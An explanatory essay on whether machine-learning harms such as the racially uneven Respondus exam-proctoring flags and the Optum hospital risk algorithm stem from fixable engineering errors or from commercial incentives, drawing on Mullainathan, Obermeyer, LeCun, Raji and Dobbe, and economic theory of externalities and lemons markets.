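# Are machine-learning failures easy engineering fixes or the result of commercial incentives?

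## What the two sides disagree about

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, police forces use them to match faces, and social media companies use them to order posts. Some of these systems harm people. Here, a failure means any behaviour by a machine-learning system in actual use that harms someone, whether or not its makers intended that behaviour.

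Researchers, companies and critics disagree about why machine-learning failures persist. The engineering view is that testing can detect most of the failures seen so far, and that engineers can correct them by changing the data, the objective or the design. The incentive view is that failures persist because those who control the systems gain from them or bear little of the loss. A smaller group holds what can be called the hard-problem view, that some failures persist because nobody yet knows how to remove them, whatever the incentives. A government that accepts the engineering view will fund testing. One that accepts the incentive view will try to change who bears the losses, and one that accepts the hard-problem view may keep certain systems out of use until researchers know how to fix them.

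### One exam tool, several faults

When the University of Southern California (USC) moved its teaching online in March 2020, it used Respondus Monitor to supervise some exams. The program records students through their webcams. If it detects no face for a certain time, it flags that stretch of video, and the instructor can review the recording to decide whether the student broke a rule. After press reports that such tools treated students of colour differently, the university asked a task force to examine its use of Respondus Monitor.

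One of its members, the communication scholar Ananny (2022), recounts in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* that the task force confirmed the tool had a higher error rate for dark-skinned students than for light-skinned ones. The vendor suggested that students of colour light their faces from the front and keep their heads still. The task force then tried to determine where the fault lay and found more than one possible answer.

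The narrowest explanation for the failure was the face-detection component. The vendor said that more data and better models would close the gap and promised an update, but told the university that it could not have the improvement independently verified. A second possible cause was the assumption that every student has a quiet room where nothing moves. The university had provided such rooms on campus but not at home, and the task force suspected that a student's chance of having one depended on family income. A third was how instructors interpret flags. A flag is only a prompt to review the exam, but an instructor who repeatedly sees Black students flagged may come to believe that they cheat more. Ananny sees the university's own economics behind all of this, because large classes taught with as little labour as possible call for standardised, timed exams, which suit automated supervision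 very well.

Each description of the problem suggests a different fix, such as more training images, smaller classes or an honour code. USC chose a modest one. In January 2021 its provost told the faculty that the university would stop using Respondus Monitor but might reconsider if the company completed the changes it was working on. USC kept its large classes and its plagiarism-detection software. Three months later the University of Oregon announced in *AI proctoring tools discontinued after spring 2021* (2021) that it was giving up every tool that relies primarily on AI surveillance, with student privacy among its reasons.

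USC may not have had a failure in the sense defined above. Ananny writes that the task force found no evidence of harm or discrimination, and according to the USC Academic Senate's *DRAFT MINUTES January 2021* (2021), the provost knew of no incidents at the university itself. The university acted on an unequal error rate and on worries about its possible effects.

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif, Kinney and colleagues, 2022) provides better numbers. The University of Louisville study examined the same product's output for 357 students in four science courses in autumn 2020. Students with darker skin received an average of 6.07 flags per exam, compared with 1.91 for those with medium skin tones and 1.19 for those with lighter skin. The researchers also watched the 298 recordings still available and found no difference between the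 groups in apparent cheating. Only 41 students were in the darker group, and the researchers did not collect information on whether any instructor had treated a student unfairly because of a flag. There is good evidence of the unequal flagging but not of its consequences, although Yoder-Himes and colleagues argue that the extra scrutiny and stress are themselves a harm.

In April 2022 the vendor's chief scientist, Klum, and its chief executive, Smetters, tested the tool on 45,186 publicly available videos of paid volunteers talking to a camera (*Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring*). They counted 92 false flags, about one for every 500 videos. People with the darkest skin tone had a significantly higher rate in dark videos, but no skin tone did under normal lighting. At Louisville, darker-skinned students were slightly more likely to have the light behind or beside them, but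 the light's position did not correlate with flags across the sample.

These findings are hard to compare. Klum and Smetters compared dark videos with normal ones, while the Louisville team recorded where the light came from. Exam-takers also rest their heads on their hands, which volunteers chatting to a camera do not. The disagreement still matters in practice, because students can fix the gap with a desk lamp if lighting explains it, but the company has to fix it if the model is the cause.

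### How such a system comes into use

Before training a model, an organisation has to decide what the model should predict. Its goal is usually something it cannot measure directly, so it chooses a proxy target, a measurable quantity that engineers train the model to predict or increase instead. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on fairness across the whole process of building a system, gives the example of a lender that wants to know who is creditworthy but settles for predicting who will miss a payment.

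The exam tool depends on a similar substitution. The instructor cares about cheating, but the software detects things such as whether a face is in the frame, and the two don't always match. Yoder-Himes and colleagues saw possible cheating in 12 of the recordings they watched, but the software had given 8 of those 12 students its lowest priority for review. Twelve cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest a weakness that better face detection would not fix.

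Managers normally set the goal and engineers then say what the available data will support, so the two groups negotiate the target. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months observing a corporate data science team, and they describe many people and activities shaping the choice of target. Some formulations prevailed even where an alternative seemed morally preferable.

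Next, engineers collect data, which for a face detector means gathering images and marking where the faces are. If few of the images show dark skin in poor light, the model has little data for learning to detect such faces. Engineers choose and clean the images, while managers decide how much to spend on them and what the company may collect.

Training is mostly engineers' work. A computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit the examples more closely, as measured by a formula called the objective. A common objective is low average error, but a low average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the examples and the model gets one in five of them wrong, those errors add only one percentage point to the overall error rate (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01), and someone who looks only at the total may never notice them.

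Testing can reveal the gap if someone breaks the results down by group. An audit is a structured test for a given failure, run by the owner or by outsiders. At this stage the company also sets thresholds, such as how long a face may be missing before the program raises a flag. A short limit catches more students who have left the room, but also flags more who have only looked down. Engineers can measure the trade-off between the two kinds of error, but choosing a point on it means deciding whose trouble matters more, which is a manager's decision even when an engineer enters the number. Klum and Smetters write that Respondus prioritizes avoiding false flags. They also report that new algorithms, then in testing, cut such flags by about 90 per cent. They add that a low-error face detector is not the company's objective, because instructors generally want to know when a room is very dark.

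The developer, which builds a model, is often a different organisation from the deployer, which uses it on people. Respondus developed the exam tool, and about 1,500 colleges and universities deployed it. Their administrators decide whether to license it and whether a student may refuse it, and their teachers decide what to do about a flag. The engineers who know the model's weaknesses are usually no longer involved by then.

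Someone must also monitor the system after release, because both the software and the people it is used on change. Engineers can automate the checks, but managers decide whether to pay for them and whether to show anyone the results. *Respondus Monitor Enhancements* (2023), a notice from Florida Gulf Coast University to its users, reports that the tool is now tested for effects of age, gender and skin tone whenever its code changes, instead of periodically. The university, a customer, was passing on the vendor's account, and the notice gives no error rates.

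An engineer asked to repair such a system can therefore change the images, objective and tests in the middle of the process fairly easily. Managers at the developer or the deployer make most of the decisions about the goal at the start and the conditions of use at the end. Much of the disagreement between the engineering view and the incentive view comes from people having different parts of this process in mind.

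### The exchange of December 2019

The dispute became unusually public at the end of 2019, when Axios published *A tug-of-war over biased AI*. The article divided people who wanted to reform AI into "bias-fixers", who believed better mathematics could remove bias from the systems, and "bias-blockers", who believed AI should not be used at all for some high-stakes decisions.

Axios put most of the large technology companies on the side that considers these failures fixable. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019), a newspaper essay by a University of Chicago economist, prompted the Axios report. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, approved of the essay and wrote that bias in data can be fixed.

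The other camp was more mixed. Abeba Birhane of University College Dublin wanted developers to ask whether a tool is necessary. Cathy O'Neil, who audits AI systems, objected that private actors use these systems for commercial gain while citizens cannot examine them. Emily Bender of the University of Washington had argued that researchers should leave some technical work undone. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, wanted the field to treat its products as interventions in society. Joy Buolamwini of MIT had shown in 2017 that major facial recognition systems did badly on women and people with darker skin. Companies responded by gathering more data and raising accuracy, but she argued that nobody should use the technology without tight regulation.

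The Axios division usefully records who took which side, but it does not match the division between the engineering view and the incentive view. A blocker may reject a system for reasons unrelated to profit. Birhane's examples included software that claimed to tell a person's sexuality from a photograph, which a charity could build as easily as a company. She would be unlikely to welcome a more accurate version. Of the objections Axios collected, O'Neil's comes closest to the incentive view.

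Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that systems meant to predict social outcomes, such as how well an applicant will do a job or whether a defendant will reoffend, fail because nobody can predict the future. This is a severe form of the hard-problem view, since even a well-meaning company that spent freely could sell a product that does not work.

Hardly anyone in the exchange held either main view without qualification. Mullainathan was optimistic only if there was proper regulation, which he said did not yet exist. He asked for a well-funded agency with trained auditors, which suggests he did not expect companies to fix everything unprompted. On the other side, Ananny, who looks beyond the software to the university's business model, grants that some algorithmic mistakes are one-offs that people can correct fairly easily.

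### Three questions with separate answers

It helps to ask three questions about any failure instead of choosing a side. Can anyone detect it? Does anyone know how to fix it? Will whoever controls the system apply the fix? The answers can vary independently, and each side's view depends on a different combination of them.

| | Can anyone detect it? | Is a fix known? | Will the controller apply it? |
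|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering view | Yes, by testing | Yes, in most cases | Yes, once the fault is known |
| Incentive view | Yes or no; owners may prefer not to look | Yes, or at least a large improvement | No, unless leaving the fault costs them more |
| Hard-problem view | Yes or no | No, or only in part | Willingness would not be enough |

Strictly, the engineering view consists of only the first two answers. But people who call failures easy to fix usually expect them to be fixed, and that expectation depends on the third answer. Supporters of the incentive view can overlook that leaving a failure unrepaired is evidence of bad motives only if an improvement was available.

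For the exam tool, the answers depend on where one locates the fault. Two universities and the vendor found that error rates differed by skin tone, so outsiders could detect the technical fault. The company says it has a far better detector. It is harder to establish whether the company applied the improvement fully, because it had refused to allow USC independent verification, though it later published a test on videos that others can download. The quiet-room assumption has a known fix, but programmers cannot supply it. Smaller classes are another known fix, which USC had the power to apply but did not.

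Even the first question can end in dispute. In the Netherlands, a student, Robin Pocornie, brought a complaint against VU Amsterdam over a rival exam tool, Proctorio. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights at first thought discrimination plausible enough to require the university to disprove it, and the university responded with a statistical report by one of its own professors. In October 2023 the Institute found no discrimination in her individual case but faulted the university for handling her complaint without sufficient care, VU Amsterdam reported in *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023). The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, which had criticised the professor's report, objected in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that the Institute had considered her case in isolation and had not examined the software's general behaviour. Evidence of a gap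 in averages across hundreds of students may not establish that one particular student was harmed.

Even when a harmful system has no technical fix, there is a known remedy, which is to stop using it, as USC did by sending a letter. So the lack of a technical fix cannot by itself explain why a harmful system stays in service. Someone has judged that its benefits outweigh its harms. When the company receives the benefits and other people suffer the harms, the incentive view applies to that judgement, even though the hard-problem view is right about the technology.

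Many repairs offer little evidence on the third question. On both main views, one would expect a company to correct an embarrassing fault that is cheap to fix. The informative cases are those in which the company knows of the fault, has a fix available, and would lose money by applying it.

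## The case that failures are engineering errors that can be found and fixed

In a December 2019 essay, Mullainathan compares two studies he co-wrote, one of employers who discriminated against Black job applicants and one of a computer program that discriminated against Black patients. He argues that the program's bias was easier to find and correct. The study of the program is some of the best evidence for the engineering view.

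### A résumé study and a hospital algorithm

For the earlier study, published in 2004, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand invented a large bank of résumés and gave a random half of them distinctively Black names. Every day they collected job advertisements and faxed applications, and they set up voicemail numbers to receive the replies. Months passed before they had anything to analyse. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more calls for interview.

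The finding was an average across many employers, so it could not establish that any particular firm had discriminated, although Mullainathan notes that later researchers have been finding ways to do so. Even if it had identified a firm, fixing the problem would have required changing how hiring managers think, and he writes that training against implicit bias (prejudice people are unaware of holding) has a modest effect at best.

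The second study concerned software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. It required no undercover work because the researchers could, in effect, test the program on hundreds of thousands of patients and compare the results by race. They traced the bias to a single design choice. They built a prototype without the bias, and so did the manufacturer.

Mullainathan recalls a portrait his family had taken at Sears when he was a child, soon after they moved from India to Los Angeles. The prints showed little more than their teeth and the whites of their eyes, because the equipment had been set up for white skin. He argues that a camera like that is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

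### Spending in place of sickness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American hospitals and insurers use to rank patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments, but are too expensive to offer to everyone. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

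The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a yearly risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile as candidates for the programme, and asked the family doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The researchers then compared the scores with how ill the patients were in the year the scores were meant to predict.

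Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients at any given score.

The developers had trained the software to predict next year's medical spending without using race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white ones. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust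 of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. If a group receives less care for the same illness, an accurate forecast of its spending will understate its needs.

In an invented example, a hospital has three patients and two places on its programme, and its software forecasts the coming year perfectly. Ann and Beth are equally sick, and Carl is healthier. Ann sees her specialists regularly, but Beth cannot easily leave work and misses appointments, so her care costs $1,800 less than Ann's.

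| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending | Rank by spending | Rank by health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $9,000 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| Carl | 3 | $8,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Beth | 4 | $7,200 | 3 | 1 (tied) |

The hospital gives the places to Ann and Carl if it ranks by spending, but to Ann and Beth if it ranks by health. Better forecasting would not help Beth, because the software already predicted her spending correctly. Engineers have to change what it predicts from spending to health.

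Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way but on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group with the model that predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent with the one that predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent with the one that predicted active chronic conditions.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and did not change the rest of the software. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent.

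The study's most striking estimate, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, needs more caution. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This required knowing how ill everyone had turned out to be, which a hospital choosing patients in advance does not know. The 26.7 per cent from the model trained on chronic conditions is a better guide to what working software could deliver, and even that is nearly double the share from the model trained on cost.

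Doctors could correct the ranking but did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent, so in this hospital changing the software's target would have done far more than relying on people to notice its mistakes.

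### Misunderstanding or money

In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, a conference talk given before the study appeared, Mullainathan (2019) offered two theories of why the manufacturer chose spending. One was "follow the money," meaning that hospitals and insurers care about dollars, so their software is built around dollars too. The other was that the developers misunderstood the choice. Spending data were easy to get, and people in health care switch so freely between talking about health and talking about cost that the developers may not have seen the consequences.

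Mullainathan and his colleagues contacted the manufacturer more or less on a whim, expecting it to explain why they were wrong. Instead, the company checked the finding on its own data and asked how to fix the problem. Mullainathan concluded that misunderstanding was a large part of the cause, at least in this case.

The company's cooperation is weaker evidence than he suggests. A company that had chosen to predict spending to please its customers might also cooperate once it knew that academics were about to publish. Obermeyer and colleagues report that non-profit hospitals, university groups and government agencies had built similar tools that also predicted cost, which is a better argument for misunderstanding. Profit cannot be the whole explanation if non-profit organisations did the same thing, although they too have budgets to protect.

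The repair also had disadvantages. Patients in the top group of the cost model accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending, compared with 12.1 per cent for those in the top group of the chronic-conditions model. The second model is better for a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients, but a hospital that mainly wants to find its most expensive patients would do worse by switching. The Society of Actuaries had also compared the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost, so a developer that moved to predicting health would probably have looked worse than its rivals. The index that the manufacturer tested still included cost, which may have reduced these disadvantages.

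Some corrections seem to involve even smaller trade-offs. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two ways to adjust the formula the American government uses to pay private insurers for covering Medicare patients. Using data on more than 4.3 million people, the researchers found that both methods met their targets for fair spending without sacrificing predictive performance.

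Mullainathan gave a similar example from the courts. He and his colleagues trained a model on New York data to predict which defendants would commit crimes if released before trial. In their simulation, using the model could reduce crime by about a quarter without changing the jail population. The gain was about the same when they also required equal release rates for all races. They had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the result is less certain than one from an experiment in real courts. It still suggests that engineers who are asked to add fairness to an objective can sometimes do so without losing much of the benefit.

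### What happened to the corrected system

It is harder to establish whether hospitals ever used the improved version. In March 2019, Mullainathan told his audience that the manufacturer would start rolling out an adjusted algorithm. By October, Obermeyer and colleagues described a rollout as the goal for a future round of development, and in December Mullainathan wrote of a prototype. None of these accounts describes a hospital using the corrected software to choose patients.

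The study did not name the manufacturer, but journalists soon identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Although Mullainathan had found the company agreeable in private, it publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading", Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. This is partly true, since doctors did take part in the decisions, but their contribution at the hospital in the study was small.

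On 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that its product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, as the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In their letter, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

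A later review article, *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI*, states that Optum changed its algorithm to make it fairer and more accurate about who was at risk. It gives no reference or figures. Optum may well have put the correction into use, but one unsupported sentence is weak evidence that it did. The 84 per cent reduction is still a result from a test on stored data.

The study prompted work elsewhere. NIHCM's *Research Insights* records that the researchers offered other organisations free help in removing bias from health algorithms, and Mullainathan says that many health systems accepted. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) published a paper on testing its own risk models for the same bias. Detecting bias has also become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method called AEquity, which its developers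 tried on the same choice between predicting cost and predicting health. They report that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, was enough to find the less biased target.

### Algorithms as evidence of discrimination

In 2018 Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published a paper arguing that algorithms, under the right regulation, can help to reduce discrimination. Much of the argument, as Mullainathan presents it, is that discrimination by people is hard to prove. To show that a manager rejected an applicant because of race, a court needs to know what the manager was trying to achieve and what would have happened had the applicant been white. The manager may lie about both, or may not know, since psychologists have found that people can discriminate without realising it.

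Software leaves better evidence of discrimination than human recruiters do. Developers have to specify in code the quantity a model should predict. An investigator who has the model can also change one fact about an applicant, run it again and compare the results. To learn something similar about human recruiters, researchers have to send out thousands of invented résumés. Because investigators need records, Mullainathan wants regulation to force companies to store all the inputs. He says that someone who meant to discriminate under such a rule would do best to avoid algorithms altogether.

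An audience member asked Mullainathan how record-keeping would work for the many models that companies retrain as new data arrive. He conceded that storage becomes difficult for something as large as Google's search engine, but said it is usually easy for smaller systems. He added that the written objective stays the same even when the model keeps changing.

Changing one input would not have exposed the bias in the hospital algorithm, though. The algorithm did not take race as an input, so two patients who differed only in race would have received identical scores. Comparing predicted with actual spending would not have revealed the bias either. The researchers found it because the hospital held detailed health records that they could compare with the scores. Finding this kind of bias requires independent information about what matters, which the developer may never have collected. Record-keeping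 rules that covered only a model's inputs and predictions would not capture that information.

Mullainathan also uses this argument against simply withdrawing biased software. Amazon reportedly built a résumé-screening program and abandoned it because it was sexist. He inferred that the program had learned to predict which applicants Amazon's recruiters would pick, and so had copied their preferences. Many people saw its removal as a victory, but he pointed out that Amazon still had the hiring process that produced the data, and that this process is harder to inspect.

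### The comparison with cars and aircraft

One repaired algorithm does not show that engineers can make a whole technology safe, so some supporters of the engineering view cite older machines that people made safer by building them, watching them fail and improving the design.

Yann LeCun has made the comparison for years, mainly to argue against the fear that AI will escape human control. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that a machine able to take over the world would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once. He compared such a machine to a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. LeCun labelled the post not really serious, but Muehlhauser thought the label applied only to a proposal later in the post to build a second AI that would destroy the first.

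Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent machine, and that the worry was about harm as a side effect. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system pursuing an objective that covers only some variables will often push the others to extremes, including some that people care about. The hospital algorithm had a much milder form of this fault, because its objective included spending but not health. The fault came from one choice that looked reasonable and was standard in the industry, rather than from a series of stupid mistakes.

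By 2023 LeCun had switched his analogy from cars to aircraft. He told TIME in *Yann LeCun* (2023) that airliners became very safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and that AI was in the same situation. He added that nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. The magazine's editors inserted a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. LeCun also said engineers had not even begun to solve the safety of superintelligent AI, because they did not yet have a good design for one. He was therefore predicting a fix for such systems, whereas Mullainathan had described a fix that was already built.

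LeCun gave one example of refinement in software already in use. He told TIME that Facebook's automatic detection of hate speech had risen from about 25 per cent to 95 per cent in roughly five years, and he credited models that work across many languages. The interview does not make clear what the percentages measure. If they cover only posts that Facebook took down, they leave out hate speech that neither the software nor users caught. LeCun was working for Meta, Facebook's owner, at the time, and he acknowledged that this coloured his opinion to some extent. He added that the motives people attribute to the company were not the ones he saw inside it.

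*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published in *Dædalus*, also discusses cars, but without repeating the argument that AI will become safe as other machines did. LeCun says that automatic emergency braking, which relies on neural networks to recognise obstacles, became mandatory in Europe and led to 40 per cent fewer frontal collisions. The reference for this figure is a 2015 paper on low-speed braking systems and rear-end crashes, which is poor support for a claim about a later European mandate. In any case, the example concerns machine learning as a remedy for the failures of human drivers, so it is little evidence of how well engineers can fix the failures of machine learning.

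Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates draws a different lesson from cars. In a July 2023 blog post, he compared the present stage of AI to the uncertain period before speed limits and seat belts, in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted. Kelly reported for CNN that he considered the risks "manageable". According to *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023), he wrote that people did not ban cars after the first crash but adopted speed limits, safety standards, licensing requirements and drunk-driving laws. He also opposed a temporary pause in AI development.

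Nearly everything on Gates's list is a law. LeCun credits skilled engineers for safe aircraft, while Gates credits mostly rules for safer cars, and only the history of car safety can settle how much engineering and rules each contributed. Readers persuaded by Gates have reason to expect that AI failures can be controlled, but not that companies will control them on their own.

People also have to learn that a system has failed before they can refine it. Everyone can see a plane crash, and investigators can examine the wreckage. But Beth, in the invented hospital, never learns that software ranked her below a healthier patient. Her doctor sees a middling score, and the hospital sees a program that predicts costs accurately. For failures like this, the process that made aircraft safer cannot begin until someone looks for them.

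### The condition of proper regulation

Mullainathan's optimism depends on "proper regulation", and he does not claim that anyone will look for failures unprompted. He asks for an agency of trained auditors, who would need records to examine, so he wants companies to carefully store everything that goes into an algorithm, including the data they used to create and test it. He points to financial markets, where firms already keep and report extensive records without giving up their commercial secrets.

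New York has since introduced something close to this for insurers. The state told them that they should not use outside data or AI systems until a comprehensive assessment has shown that they do not discriminate unfairly, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. If an assessment finds a disproportionate effect on some group, the insurer must look for a less biased alternative, and it remains responsible for tools it buys from others. The guidance covers underwriting and pricing, so it may not apply to software that a hospital uses to decide who gets a nurse.

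The technical part of Mullainathan's case doesn't depend on regulation, because engineers knew how to correct the hospital algorithm without it. But this kind of fix works only if there is a better target for the algorithm to predict. In his talk, Mullainathan said that machine learning works when one measurable variable captures nearly everything a decision is meant to achieve, and that the biggest problems in the field arise when none does. He called parole a terrible use for algorithms because the risk of another crime is only a small part of what a parole board has to weigh.

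Finding the fault depended more on circumstances. Mullainathan said researchers very rarely get to study such an algorithm from the inside, and Obermeyer and colleagues say that secrecy normally forces outsiders to guess at causes. Yet the manufacturer held data on 3.7 million patients and could have run the same comparison years earlier, but apparently did so only when academics contacted it. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would in future carry out basic audits before a product reached patients, though no rule requires them to.

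The argument most needs regulation at the point where a company decides whether to apply the fix. Optum deserves credit for starting work on a correction before the study was published and before New York's officials wrote to it, so at least the first steps were voluntary. But it already knew that the researchers had found the fault, and the repair let it keep cost in the formula. Mullainathan's comparison between software and people still holds up well, because a company can correct an algorithm far more easily than it can correct a thousand hiring managers. But that doesn't give the company a reason to start.

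## The case that commercial incentives stand in the way of repair

A company that knows how to correct a fault still has to decide whether the correction is worth the money. Supporters of the incentive view think companies often decide that it is not, and that this can happen without bad engineering or bad intentions. The people harmed may not be customers, and customers may be unable to tell a good product from a bad one. The company may have chosen what its model predicts because predicting it is profitable. A company that pays for a repair may also lose business to a competitor that doesn't. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Better information for buyers, for example, does not help a stranger whom the product injures.

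### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the company and its customers, so the price doesn't include it. The economist Arthur Pigou analysed the problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), using examples such as a railway whose engines throw off sparks that damage nearby woods. The loss falls on whoever owns the woods, so the railway has little reason to pay for safer engines.

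The idea also appears in technical research on AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) define an accident as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. In their example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase in its path because its objective doesn't take vases into account. They propose research on general remedies, such as penalising a robot for changing its surroundings, and say that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities.

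Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, reply that this definition assumes a benevolent designer who would have prevented the harm had he foreseen it. In practice, they argue, those who control a system choose its goals, and sometimes choose them knowing that less influential people will suffer. The robot can illustrate their point. The engineers will soon add a penalty for breaking the vase if it belongs to the customer, but they may never be told to protect it, even if they know how, if it belongs to a neighbour who cannot complain.

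Raji and Dobbe's main example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix gave contestants its customers' film ratings with the names removed, and researchers worked out how to identify people in the data. A group of subscribers sued, and Netflix cancelled the contest. American law gives unusually strong protection to records of what people watch. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have compromised as readily without that protection, since more accurate recommendations improved its product. They contrast this with screen addiction among young people, where companies face less legal risk and, in their view, have changed little. The comparison suggests that liability has an effect, but it can't show how large the effect is, because nobody can know what Netflix would have done under a weaker law.

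Whether a firm gains from repairing a fault can depend on who pays for the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm's product does $20m of harm to outsiders. The repair would cost the firm $2m in engineering and $5m in lost revenue (treated here as pure profit), for a total of $7m. If the firm leaves the fault in place, it pays only the share of the $20m that victims, courts or regulators recover.

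| | Firm expects to pay 10% of the harm | Firm expects to pay 40% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving the fault | $2m | $8m |
| Cost of repairing it | $7m | $7m |
| Cheaper choice for the firm | Leave it | Repair it |

The fault, the fix and the engineers are the same in both columns. A firm that cares only about money makes the repair when *s* × *H* is greater than *C* + *R*, where *s* is the share of the harm it expects to pay for, *H* is the harm, *C* is the engineering cost and *R* is the lost revenue. Here the break-even share is 7 ÷ 20, or 35 per cent. The firm's expected share, *s*, is the chance that it will have to pay multiplied by the fraction of the harm it would then pay for, so a one-in-four chance of paying for 40 per cent of the harm comes to 10 per cent.

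In this example, the lost revenue matters more than the engineers' bill. If the repair did not reduce revenue, the break-even share would fall to 10 per cent. This may be one reason the maker of the hospital algorithm cooperated so readily, since its repair kept cost in the formula.

Organisations that don't seek profit can also leave others to bear the harm they cause. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a formula that Idaho used to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When recipients reported sudden cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state had calculated them, and was told only that the formula was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced disclosure, which revealed that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and built the formula from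 the rest. Idaho had no shareholders, but the losses fell on people with very little power over the state.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. People shopping for a used car cannot easily tell a good one from a bad one, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average, and buyers offer even less. A developer that spends heavily on making its model reliable has a similar problem if customers cannot see the difference and so won't pay for it.

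Raji and colleagues think that many AI products do not work. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. Some products were meant to do the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others were carelessly designed or failed in conditions their makers had not tested. In other cases, the seller exaggerated or misdescribed what the product could do.

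In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and the service wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon answered that police should set the service to report a match only at 95 or 99 per cent confidence. But Raji and colleagues found that the company's own blog posts and campaigns had used 80 or 85 per cent, and that the advice to use a higher threshold was deep in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the default. Police forces that bought the service could therefore get bad matches even when they wanted accurate ones.

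Even an expert buyer can take a long time to discover that a product doesn't work. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62m over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. The project ended without any doctor trusting it on real patients. Raji and colleagues quote a venture capitalist who said IBM excelled at selling to people with "asymmetrically less knowledge". Raji and Dobbe also describe technical causes. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on evidence from very few patients. IBM's incentives may explain why the hospital bought the tool, but not why it was so hard to build.

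Raji and colleagues selected cases in which products had failed, so their collection is good evidence of how products fail but cannot show how often they do. It still casts doubt on the engineering view's assumption that there is a basically useful product to repair.

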